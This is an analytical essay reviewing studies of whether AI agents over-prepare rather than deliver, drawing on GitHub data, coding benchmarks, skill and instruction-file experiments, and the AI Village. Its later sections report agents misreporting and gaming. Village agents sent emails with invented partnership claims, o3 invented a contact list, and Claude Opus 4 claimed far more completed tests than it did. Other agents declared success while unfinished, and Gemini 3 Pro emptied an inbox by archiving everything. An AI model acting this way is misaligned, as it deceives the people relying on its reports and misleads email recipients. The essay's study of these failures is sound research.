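Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

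This looks like what we would expect if programmers or their agents were spending the extra effort on preparation. Demirer and colleagues instead think the bottleneck is human work later in the process, because someone still has to review the changes, combine them and decide what to publish. In their model, code and human effort are strong complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (anything below 1 indicates complements), but they chose that number to fit the shrinking gains, so the good fit isn't separate evidence for a bottleneck.

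Their results for autocomplete show a similar drop, from 36% more commits to 10% more releases. Autocomplete only suggests code while a person types, so it can't spend an afternoon on planning documents. The gap can therefore arise without agents that prepare too much, although the programmers themselves might be preparing too much.

App store data give another reason to doubt that people over-prepare. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. The number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. These developers finished and published something, so if they made a mistake, it may have been doing too little testing and too little research into what people wanted. Users also may not have found the new apps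 yet.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The researchers can attribute an increase of about 50% to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time and might have other causes.

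Pull requests for new features grew 2.1 times and those for bug fixes 2.6 times, while the total grew 1.8 times. Those for tests, documentation, cleanup and similar maintenance grew only as fast as the total, so the extra work doesn't look like preparation. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

There was clear evidence of a bottleneck in review. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The company kept up mainly by having AI tools do more of the reviewing. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to approval.

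A bottleneck therefore seems to better explain the gap that Demirer and colleagues found. But neither study measures reading, planning or abandoned attempts, which leave no pull request behind. He and colleagues sorted pull requests by their titles and branch names, so tests that a developer added with a new feature probably counted as part of it. The company had also made pull requests its target, which would discourage preparation that didn't produce one.

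One way people prepare to use AI coding agents is by writing instruction files for them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million such files on GitHub named AGENTS.md and 870,000 named CLAUDE.md. Writing one may take a few minutes and help with every later task, so these counts are weak evidence about whether people write too many.

### What might carry over to language models

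Present bias causes endless delay only in someone whose preferences change as the work gets closer and who doesn't expect them to. A language model working on a single task has no obvious equivalent. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but usually by the same factor at every step, like the γ in the earlier fork example. An agent that discounts this way can be impatient, but it won't keep planning to do the work at the next step and then change its mind. An agent that works over many sessions could still put off the writing every time if it assumes that a later session will do it, as in the button problem. This could happen even if it finds the work no more burdensome today than tomorrow.

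The explanation of procrastination as escape assumes that the task causes unpleasant feelings. An agent's switch from a hard bug to its notes is poor evidence that language models have such feelings, because the agent could have learned that sequence from text by people who were avoiding something. Similarly, an agent's choice of small steps is poor evidence that it finds completing them rewarding in itself, unless its training rewarded small steps.

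Several of the other mechanisms don't require feelings or a changing self. An agent can compare the next small step with the next large one and ignore the overall budget. It can count completed items because their value is hard to estimate. It can also overestimate how much information it will need, particularly if it plans before seeing any of the material. Saving memory might matter too, since an agent that could lose track of a minor task has a reason to do it immediately.

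The apartment game could easily test some of this. All the work falls within one short session and the reward for points comes only afterwards, so present bias gives little reason to prefer either kind of task. If an agent still began with the small tasks, an experimenter could tell it the points per piece of information for each kind of task and see whether it switched. If it did, it had probably been comparing the tasks badly.

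## Preparation in coding benchmarks and whether it pays

Coding benchmarks are useful for detecting over-preparation in AI agents because the deliverable is clear, usually a patch that has to pass hidden tests, and researchers can count every file the agent opened while working on it. These counts show how agents divide their work. Several experiments now test whether preparation helps by giving some agents more of it than others.

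### Sorting an agent's actions

Most coding agents act by typing commands, so researchers have to decide what each command was for. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) classifies commands by keyword. A command that prints a file counts as reading, and the same command with text redirected into a file counts as writing. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção) also uses the command's output. Its 13 categories separate clean edits from edits that cause a syntax error, and tests that pass from tests that fail. *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) uses a small language model to label each action from the command and the agent's reasoning before it. The model's labels matched the researchers' own 94% of the time, on 20 examples of each type.

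Such labels aren't always this reliable. When *Agent trajectories as programs* compared how four language models classified agents' procedures, models from different families agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

Even a perfect labeller would have trouble with actions that serve two purposes. In ProgramBench, agents have to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but not inspect. Running the copy is preparation when the agent wants to learn what the program does, and checking when it wants to compare outputs. Yang and colleagues count both as "probing". Mehtiyev and Assunção count a script that reproduces a bug as validation, although agents often write it before the fix. Balepur and colleagues saw agents write short programs that both examined and changed the code in a single step.

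Planning is the hardest part to see because it happens mostly in the agent's reasoning, which produces no commands and which some developers hide. Mehtiyev and Assunção put explicit "think" actions in a leftover category with changing directories and submitting the patch. A study can therefore report very little planning because its method couldn't count it.

The share of an agent's work that counts as reading also depends on the unit of measurement. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. About 95% of the tokens were earlier context that the model processed again at each call. Measured in tokens, nearly all of the agent's work was therefore reading, although the agent hadn't chosen to do most of it. Shares from studies with different categories or units aren't comparable, so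 comparisons between agents in the same study are more useful.

### How much of the work is preparation

Balepur and colleagues built 6,840 small editing tasks, such as adding a parameter and passing it to every function that needs it, and gave them to six agents. Editing took 36% of the agents' actions, reading 22%, analysing how the code fits together 14%, searching 11%, testing 8% and everything else 9%. Reading and analysis, which the researchers together call understanding, took as many actions as editing. But only 69% of the reading and 56% of the analysis came before the first edit, and some of the rest was probably checking.

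Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues compared three agents on SWE-bench in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025). Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) credits them with finding that agents spend more of their activity navigating the repository than writing patches, but their paper gives step counts rather than shares for either activity. They infer from the location of the patches that agents usually find the right file and then spend most of their effort exploring inside it.

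One of their cases comes close to over-preparation. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was ignoring users' instructions to skip certain files. An agent called Prometheus correctly worked out that the filter ran too late and planned a fix. It then kept gathering information about how Pylint handles its settings until it hit a limit, and never wrote the patch. That information was relevant, since another agent failed partly because its code couldn't reach those settings, but Prometheus might have learned it sooner by trying a patch. On a different task, Prometheus's habit of studying the repository helped it find a small fix that fit the project's existing design, while the other two agents produced complicated changes that didn't work.

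Claude Code can also hand preparation to sub-agents, separate assistants with their own context. The engineer's records include 106 completed tasks for which the main agent waited for a sub-agent. "Explore" sub-agents, which search the code, did 57 of them, "Plan" sub-agents, which design an implementation, did 11, and general-purpose sub-agents did 38. The Explore and Plan sub-agents edited no files, yet they used about 81% of the tokens for these tasks.

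Planning runs were the slowest, with a median of 577 seconds, compared with 107 for exploring and 56 for general-purpose work. Their median of 78,000 tokens seems to come from the main session's log, which covers only the last call of each run. Over all their calls, the 11 planning runs used 10.9 million tokens, or about a million each. That was only about 1% of the tokens in the engineer's records, so the plans could have saved as many tokens as they used by preventing a little rework. Vartziotis and colleagues were studying energy use and didn't measure whether the plans saved that much.

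### Models that write early and stop

ProgramBench provides the clearest contrary case. Its 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, and the median original has about 8,600 lines of code. Yang and colleagues gave nine models up to six hours and 1,000 steps for each program. No model fully rebuilt any of them in May 2026, though some came close on a few. For the four models they examined in detail, writing was the largest category of action:

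| Model | Writing, share of turns | Commands per task (median) | Changes to existing files per run (mean) | Programs passing at least 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.7% | 157 | 3.3 | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 868 | 18.3 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 92 | 10.1 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 40.2% | 17 | 1.2 | 0% |

Probing the original took another 23–34% of turns, and reading took 13–16%. If we count all the probing as preparation, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent slightly more turns preparing than writing, while Opus 4.7 still spent clearly more turns writing.

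GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in one turn and hardly revised it. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. It stopped voluntarily after a median of 17 commands, not because it hit a limit. Across all nine models, agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. GPT 5.4 cost $0.33 a run, compared with $3.81 for Opus 4.7, but an agent that stops after 17 commands has probably done too little probing, revision, or both to match the original program, as the task required.

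Running more commands didn't reliably produce better results either. Sonnet 4.6 ran more than five times as many commands as Opus 4.7 and cost $27.09 a run, but it came close on about half as many programs.

These results count against the idea that capable agents favour preparation whatever the task. They don't rule out such a preference in other kinds of work. Rebuilding a program requires a lot of code, so an agent has to start writing at some point, whereas fixing a bug may take an hour of reading and a one-line change.

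### Scoring overthinking

*The Danger of Overthinking*, from February 2025, was the first systematic attempt to measure whether agents think when they should be acting. The researchers ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. Their abstract gives the number of trajectories as 4,018 and their results section as 3,908. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from outside, and they describe three forms of it:

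- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. In their illustration, an agent asked to add one command-line option writes out 20 planning steps and ends the task without carrying any of them out.
- In rogue actions, the agent issues several dependent commands at once instead of waiting for the result of the first.
- In premature disengagement, the agent stops because it has predicted how things will turn out, without checking.

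The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each trajectory a single score from 0 to 10 without being told whether the fix had worked. A score of 3 or less meant the agent interacted properly with its environment, and 8 or more meant it ignored feedback completely.

Only analysis paralysis is a form of over-preparation, and since all three go into one score, we can't tell how much of a high score comes from it.

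To validate the judge, four experts scored 20 trajectories by hand. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.80 between the experts' scores and the judge's, but the plot behind it shows averages for just four models. If they calculated the correlation from those four points, the experts and the judge ranked the models in the same order except for one swap between neighbours. Two random orderings would agree at least that well one time in six.

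Models with higher scores solved fewer tasks. Among reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, each extra point on the average score was associated with a solve rate 7.9 percentage points lower. Among the other models, the drop was 15.9 percentage points. Reasoning models also scored higher, averaging 3.5 against 2.2 for the others.

The correlation compares different models, so it may partly reflect their ability. A weak model could both overthink and fail because it doesn't understand what is happening. The paper suggests a similar explanation, because the smaller models within two model families had higher overthinking scores.

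They also used the score to choose between attempts. OpenAI's o1, at a low reasoning setting, solved 21.0% of tasks. When they ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. So the score helps predict which attempt will fail, but an attempt that planned too much might have failed with less planning too. When o1 at a high reasoning setting used a built-in format for calling tools instead of writing commands as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The new format could easily have helped in ways other than reducing overthinking, such as by preventing badly formed commands.

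Agents have since become much better at these tasks. The best one in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, using Claude Opus 4.5, solved 79%. It spent its early steps on the code itself and made its first edit around the ninth step on average. The Claude models in ProgramBench switched between probing and writing throughout their runs. These newer agents seem to do much of their preparation by reading files and running programs, which the overthinking score was not designed to detect. An agent that opens thirty files in a row is interacting with its environment, so it could get a low score while preparing far too much.

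### Why failed runs are longer

Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for all three agents, by between 12.6% and 82.5%. The gap was largest for OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, where successful runs averaged 54 steps and failed runs averaged 99. They suggest that stopping hopeless runs early could save computation.

The extra steps did not necessarily cause the failures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It takes 20 steps on each easy task and solves 90 of them, and takes 60 steps on each hard task and solves 30. Its successes average 30 steps and its failures 55, so failed runs are 83% longer even though the number of steps never affected a result. Failure can also lengthen a run directly, because an agent stops when its tests pass and keeps trying when they fail.

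Real agents seem to work this way. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, every agent took more steps on harder tasks. Longer runs failed more often overall, but among agents attempting the same task, those with longer runs succeeded more often.

Balepur and colleagues confirmed by experiment that task difficulty is a common cause of extra preparation and failure. They gave agents two classes (units of code) that did nearly the same calculation in different ways, and asked them to move everything equivalent into one shared class. They then increased only the difficulty, by lengthening the classes from 5 lines to 200. As the classes grew, agents read and analysed far more, edited only modestly more, and succeeded less often. More reading and analysis also went with failure on SWE-bench Verified, but the correlation with success was only −0.20, which explains about 4% of the variation in results.

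A long run isn't necessarily full of preparation, either. On one task in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, an agent using GPT-4 took 36 actions and one using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37. The GPT-4 agent found the right file, then made repeated edits, with 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. The Claude agent explored the code, reproduced the bug, fixed it with one edit and checked the result.

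Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). These correlations seem to favour preparation, but they may reflect other differences between the models. For example, Claude 3 Opus edited at once and Claude Opus 4.5 waited, but the newer model is also better in many other ways.

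Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that each agent waited about as long before editing on complex fixes as on simple ones, although a rational agent should read more when there is more to understand. This is weak evidence against rational preparation, because they measured complexity by the number of changed lines. Some two-line fixes were too hard for every agent, so line count can be a poor measure. In Balepur and colleagues' tasks, where the researchers controlled task size directly, agents did adjust how much they read.

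Agents that spent more of their steps on validation solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.50), but that may overstate how much testing helps. Rombaut describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues changed agents' prompts to add or remove test writing. Success rates changed by at most 2.6 percentage points.

### Instruction files

Many programmers now keep instruction files for their agents, a form of preparation that researchers can easily add or remove. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with no file, with a file the agent generated using its developer's recommended command, and with the file the project's programmers wrote. The tests used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, whose projects have no such files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects that do.

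Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the SWE-bench tasks and by 2 points on the new ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.87 and 0.37). But the files also raised costs by 20% and 23%, and those increases were clearly real. Files written by programmers raised the success rate by 2.4 points compared with no file, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.21), but they did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

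The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files, so they explored more, tested more and reasoned for longer, but their results did not detectably improve. This suggests that agents that already read and test a fair amount gain little from being told to do more of both.

The script in the earlier example would be worth writing if it were used enough times. A generated instruction file seems to make each use more expensive without improving the result, so on these figures it would not be worth generating, however often it was used.

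A human-written file could still be a bargain. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it added about 15 cents to the cost of a task. If it raises the success rate by 2.4 points, each additional solved task costs about $6, which is very little to fix an important bug. The study was too small to tell whether the gain is real.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that context files did make agents based on OpenAI's Codex more efficient, but it points out that the study didn't control for how the agents received the files. The effect may well depend on that and on what the files contain. Gloaguen and colleagues found that repository overviews, which agent developers recommend, didn't help. They advise programmers to include only requirements that the project's ordinary documentation leaves out, such as unusual conventions.

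### Skills written by people and by agents

Skills are more specialised. Each is a folder of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates and reference material. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested them in *SkillsBench* on 87 tasks in eight fields, with 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Contributors drew the skills from public repositories or their own experience, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's solution. Each agent attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without.

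Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Small, focused sets of skills worked better than exhaustive ones.

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the agent first wrote its own skills and then did the task with only those. Compared with using no skills, this lowered success by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the human-written skills raised it by 18 to 25 points for the same agents. The researchers found three main causes in the trajectories. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some worked so much on the skills that they did less work on the task, and others followed skills that were wrong but written with confidence.

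This is the clearest experimental evidence that preparation can make an agent's work worse, but the researchers told the agents to prepare. Left to themselves, the agents might not have written a manual.

The size of the effect varies. *SoK* (2026) reports that self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, and in the tests in *Skill∞* (2026) they lowered it by 2.6 points. Self-written skills had no average benefit in any of these comparisons.

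The test also put self-written skills at a disadvantage, because writing general instructions is unlikely to be the fastest way to complete a single task. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agent writes the skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately, so no later tasks benefit from the effort.

Skills that a program refines automatically can do much better. *Skill∞* starts from a generic skill and optimizes it for the task. With the optimized skills, agents passed 60.7% of the SkillsBench tests, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills and 45.5% with none. Machine-written preparation can therefore improve results, at least when something improves the first draft. The pass rate doesn't account for the resources the optimization uses, so optimizing a skill would make sense mainly for a task that comes up repeatedly.

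Even good skills help only if the agent uses the right ones. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) compares agents that must load every human-written skill provided, agents that may choose which to load, and agents that must pick the useful skills out from irrelevant ones. Performance dropped substantially across these conditions, although the useful skills were available in all of them. Li and colleagues found that agents in their tests usually opened the skills they were given and that failures often came later, so finding the right skill may be a problem mainly when there are many to choose from.

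### Tools and plans made along the way

An agent can also prepare in smaller amounts while it works. In *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), Xia and colleagues gave an agent little more than a command line and prompted it to consider whether making its own tool would help. It could then write a small program for the task and use it at once. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved about 75% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 71% for the minimal scaffold it started from. The prompts also made the agent stop and reflect, which may explain part of the gain.

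These tools did better than the self-written skills in SkillsBench, perhaps because the agent made them after it had started the task and seen what it was missing. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the kinds of task.

*Learning When to Plan* (2025) is the best experiment on planning. In it, Paglieri and colleagues varied how often language-model agents planned while playing Crafter, a survival game about gathering materials and building tools. Agents that planned before every action did worse than agents that planned at intervals, and never planning also limited what agents achieved. The researchers then trained agents to decide for themselves when to plan, and these agents learned the game with less experience and reached harder goals. Coding tasks may be different, because a plan for a small bug fix seldom goes out of date as quickly as a plan in a game where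 monsters attack.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's data suggest that a prescribed way of working matters less as models improve. The scaffold SWE-agent gives its model about 350 characters of instructions, while OpenHands gives about 5,600, including an eight-phase workflow. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands solved 19.4 percentage points more tasks. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the difference was 3.8 points. The scaffolds also differ in other ways, but whatever made OpenHands better for the older model helped the newer one much less.

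### Which preparation pays

The experiments fit the idea that preparation helps when it gives the agent information it lacks and couldn't easily find during the task. An expert's notes on analysing scientific data can provide such information, but an overview of a repository usually can't, because the agent can look at the repository itself. A manual the agent writes before it starts mostly contains what it already knew, along with any mistakes.

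The differences between fields in SkillsBench support this. Human-written skills raised success rates by 28.8 percentage points in natural science, but by only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less about specialised scientific procedures in training, so a skill can add more. For ordinary programming tasks, the most useful information people can write down is probably what is specific to the project.

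By the same reasoning, reading the relevant code before changing it should help, since an agent can't otherwise know what is in an unfamiliar project. None of these experiments varied the amount of reading directly, so we can't say how much is enough. More reading won't always help. In Balepur and colleagues' task with the two classes, the agents' changes kept the code working over 90% of the time. They failed mostly because they hadn't found which individual lines differed, although they could see every line.

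## Agents given open-ended goals for days or weeks

Unlike an agent fixing a bug, an agent told to reduce global poverty has to decide for itself what to produce, and nobody can tell it when it has done enough. If capable agents favour preparation, the tendency might be clearest in work like this, but most of the evidence comes from long runs that nobody has repeated.

### How the AI Village works

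Between April and December 2025, the AI Village's organizers set 16 goals for 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, with 20 to 80 hours for each goal. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a group chat with the other agents. At first the agents ran for two hours each weekday. A little over a year after the launch, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer.

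The agents work one action at a time. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, which it reads at the start of each new session. When the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the reasons for them, so the file may record that the agent maintains a spreadsheet but not why it started one.

### Spreadsheets, benchmark documents and a ban

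Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, had the worst reputation for neglecting assigned goals. In their review of 2025, the AI Village organizers say that both worked on spreadsheets for weeks instead. We can't call all of this over-preparation, because a spreadsheet that doesn't help with the goal is a distraction. The organizers don't report how many hours the models spent on spreadsheets.

The July 2025 benchmark goal is closer to over-preparation. Three agents independently wrote nearly identical frameworks. After the organizer complained about all the documents, Claude Opus 4 began building working prototypes, each in about 25 minutes, so it could probably have started much earlier. An AI Digest summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 credits Opus 4 with 50 completed benchmarks, but the organizers wrote in their own review that Opus 4 claimed more than 50 tests and had done only a fraction of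 them.

On Day 120, o3 started trying to restore one deleted row in the group's scoresheet. It was still scrolling through old versions of the file when the goal ended on Day 133. This looks more like persistence with a failing action than a preference for preparation, since o3 already had a specific edit to make and couldn't make it.

A few weeks later, the organizers asked the agents to help one another with their recurring problems. Within minutes, o3 proposed collecting everyone's problems and remedies in a "Mutual-Aid Playbook", according to AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*. Several agents corrupted the playbook by editing it at the same time, and they repeatedly lost and restored it during the week. After an organizer moved them from documents to chat, they came up with a useful stopping rule without needing the playbook: if the same action fails twice with the same result, try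 something else.

On October 6, 2025, an organizer let each agent choose its own goal, as long as it didn't involve creating documents or spreadsheets or tracking supposed software bugs. The ban mostly worked. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that in the following week Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, and o3 tried to write a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. But on the third day Claude Opus 4.1 turned to writing a governance framework for AI and then a history of the Village. Both documents broke the ban, but they weren't really preparation, because Opus 4.1 had chosen them as its goals.

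### A campaign that could not reach anyone

Later that month the agents had two weeks to reduce global poverty as much as they could. They began with a strategy document and a spreadsheet of benefit programmes, then built a website to help people find benefits they might qualify for. This was sensible preparation, since they needed something to offer. They also prepared a Reddit campaign, with a message template for each forum, tracking links and a spreadsheet to coordinate the posts.

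Reddit blocked the agents' network when they tried to post. The agents then emailed more than 50 organizations, none of which offered to use the site, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). One organization politely refused, some sent automatic replies, and the agents reached no users.

An early trial delivery would have helped here, because trying to open a Reddit account on the first day would have taken minutes and shown that the campaign couldn't work. But preparing less wouldn't have been enough, since technical failures took up much of the two weeks. The agents spent the whole last day trying to add two missing spaces to a configuration file that they had no working way to upload.

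Some of the Village's failures came from too little preparation. While working on the poverty goal and a later goal of promoting a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most were to addresses that didn't exist, and most contained invented claims about partnerships or users. For another goal, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment that had no control group. An hour spent checking the addresses or the experiment's design would have helped a great deal.

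### A scavenger hunt and a fundraiser

In another episode, the organizers gave the agents a tool for asking humans to do things in the physical world and encouraged them to brainstorm uses. One agent proposed an artwork large enough to see from a satellite. Another suggested a scavenger hunt as more realistic. The others added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule covering 24 time zones. o3 started a flowchart and planned a dashboard, three linked datasets and a backup system for submitting data by email.

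This took about five minutes, and the organizers had asked for ideas, so it did little harm. But it shows how a plan can grow. A scavenger hunt needs locations, the locations may need metadata, and the metadata may need a dashboard. Each addition seems reasonable compared with leaving it out, but the agents should have compared it with starting the hunt. They also praised one another's suggestions, so nobody had a reason to cut anything.

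The agents took a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders more seriously. They worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". Kozobarich reports that they put more effort into building and publicising ways to verify the campaign than into reaching donors. Trust may have been a real obstacle, but a lack of verification could only deter donors who had heard of the campaign.

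The rules probably contributed to this. After the invented claims and some unwelcome thank-you emails, the organizers had told agents not to send unsolicited messages to humans. The agents also hesitated to open social media accounts. Without the most direct ways to reach people, an hour of outreach achieved less, so verification looked better by comparison. In the Village's first months, when people could join the chat and help, agents raised about $2,000 for charity.

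### One instance of each model

The Village has only one continuing instance of each model, which makes it hard to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of that instance's history. The organizers give the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded interface errors in its memory and then mistook its next misclick for another bug. A focus on spreadsheets could persist in the same way. If o3 once decided that it was in charge of a tracker and wrote this down, every later session would begin with that note in memory. Weeks of spreadsheet work might then reflect a single decision rather than dozens of independent ones.

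The agents also influence one another. When o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it existed, and they wasted more than eight hours searching for it. Five agents writing documents at the same time may therefore count as only one independent observation. The Village also tests agents on graphical interfaces, which early models handled badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once spent more than 140 minutes trying to add text to an existing document. Some of the hours that agents spent on documents were therefore spent struggling with the software, not preparing.

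Newer models seem to do better. The organizers say that GPT-5.2 hasn't shown o3's habit of abandoning its goals to work on spreadsheets, and that agents from late 2025 generally stay on task for longer. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, completed 8. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the organizers had watched it for a few weeks at most when they wrote their review.

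The habit was also still present in the Village in 2026. Kozobarich, writing when the Village included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, describes the fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders as recent. If later agents build verification systems instead of spreadsheets, the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Testing this would require running the same goal repeatedly with old and new models.

### Notes that nobody reads and notes that help

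Village agents also leave many records for their successors, including onboarding guides, histories and lists of lessons. Kozobarich finds that agents rarely consult these records. They don't point new agents to the guides, and they rediscover lessons already written down in earlier documents. By the reasoning about scripts and break-even points, even a good guide was not worth the time spent writing it if no one reads it.

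Notes did help agents in a study that gave them no goal. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and the agent's context but kept the agent's files. The agents climbed, built towers, laid out patterns and tested how objects moved, and wrote down what they learned.

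Afterwards, the researchers gave these agents and 13 newcomers four one-hour tasks. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the island's tallest peak, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The notes caused at least some of the improvement. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from its files, it built an average of two towers instead of six.

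This makes aimless exploration look better than the notes alone do. Still, 30 hours is a long time to spend to do better in a few one-hour tasks, and in one of the four, building the tallest tower, the two groups scored about the same. Some notes also did harm. One agent recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never climbed onto a platform.

The difference from the Village may be in how agents get the notes. On the island, the software put each agent's main knowledge file into its prompt at the start of every session. In the Village, an agent has to look for a guide that another agent wrote, so writing more guides won't help if the agents who need them don't open them.

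Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with GPT-5.5. These agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files than the Claude agents did, and less time acting on the island. Only one recorded building a tower. The agents had no deliverable to neglect, and the researchers had told all of them to keep their workspace clean and well organized, so the time spent on files may not reflect a preference for housekeeping. The two groups also used different software and different models, and either could explain the contrast.

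### Constitutions, artifacts and small safe changes

The political scientist Andy Hall asked a group of AI agents to write a constitution and use it to produce policy recommendations. According to Kozobarich, the constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating the process than making policy, even though they had incentives to make policy. They warned one another about getting stuck in process but kept adding to it.

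Hall wanted to study the constitution itself, so some of this work was the deliverable, as with the Village's benchmark. But the constitution grew to fifty times its original length, which Hall found unwieldy and which probably made it worse for making policy. Hall's agents are the best evidence from outside the Village that groups of agents can get stuck in preparation, and they suggest that recognising the problem isn't enough to stop it.

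*TerraLingua* (2026) placed 20 agents on a grid where they had to find food, could reproduce, and could leave written notes and plans, called artifacts. No agent could live for more than 100 steps. With minimal guidance, agents produced 5.3 artifacts each and the population lasted 1,671 steps on average. When urged to be creative, they produced 9.6 artifacts each, but the population lasted only 108 steps. They hardly foraged or reproduced, so the population barely outlived its first generation.

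Kozobarich compares this to the Village's habit of producing paperwork. I would classify it as the opposite, because the researchers encouraged the agents to make artifacts, so artifacts were the finished work, and food and offspring were the preparation. The agents started delivering too early, and populations that lived longer produced more artifacts in total.

Another condition in *TerraLingua* comes closer to testing whether agents value notes for their own sake. Agents could write artifacts, but no agent could read them. They still wrote an average of 3.3 each, although each artifact took a turn they could have used to move toward food. But they may not have realised that nobody could read the artifacts. These populations lasted longest, at 2,251 steps on average, so readable artifacts evidently aren't essential for survival. With only five runs of each condition, the ranking could easily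 change.

In January 2026, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described a different way that agents avoid the main task. Lin works at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and was running many coding agents at once on large projects such as a web browser. The agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what the others were doing. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead, so they worked for long periods without making much progress.

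The pattern of small code changes resembles the apartment game, in which people favoured small tasks over better-paid large ones, although small changes aren't preparation. They may also have been a reasonable response to the set-up, because a large change is more likely to conflict with another agent's work and no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole. Lin then had some agents plan and others complete assigned tasks, and the projects began to progress. It is unclear why the new roles would have helped so much if the agents had simply disliked hard work.

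### Stopping too soon

Before he used groups of agents, Lin asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to write a detailed plan for the browser and then carry it out. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, published three weeks after the first account, he reports that even with the plan, the agent lost track of what it was doing and often stopped to announce success when it was far from finished. He also found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take more shortcuts than GPT-5.2.

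The island agents also often declared themselves finished, even though their task had no endpoint, so the researchers set up an automatic reply to prompt them to continue. In the Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early after repeatedly promising that it would make progress this time. When one agent announced that it was wrapping up for the day, others did the same. The organizers eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents.

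Agents can also meet a goal in name only. Gemini 3 Pro was supposed to clear its inbox, and did so by archiving every email at once. This is the opposite of over-preparation, because the agent emptied the inbox almost immediately and skipped the work that makes an empty inbox useful.

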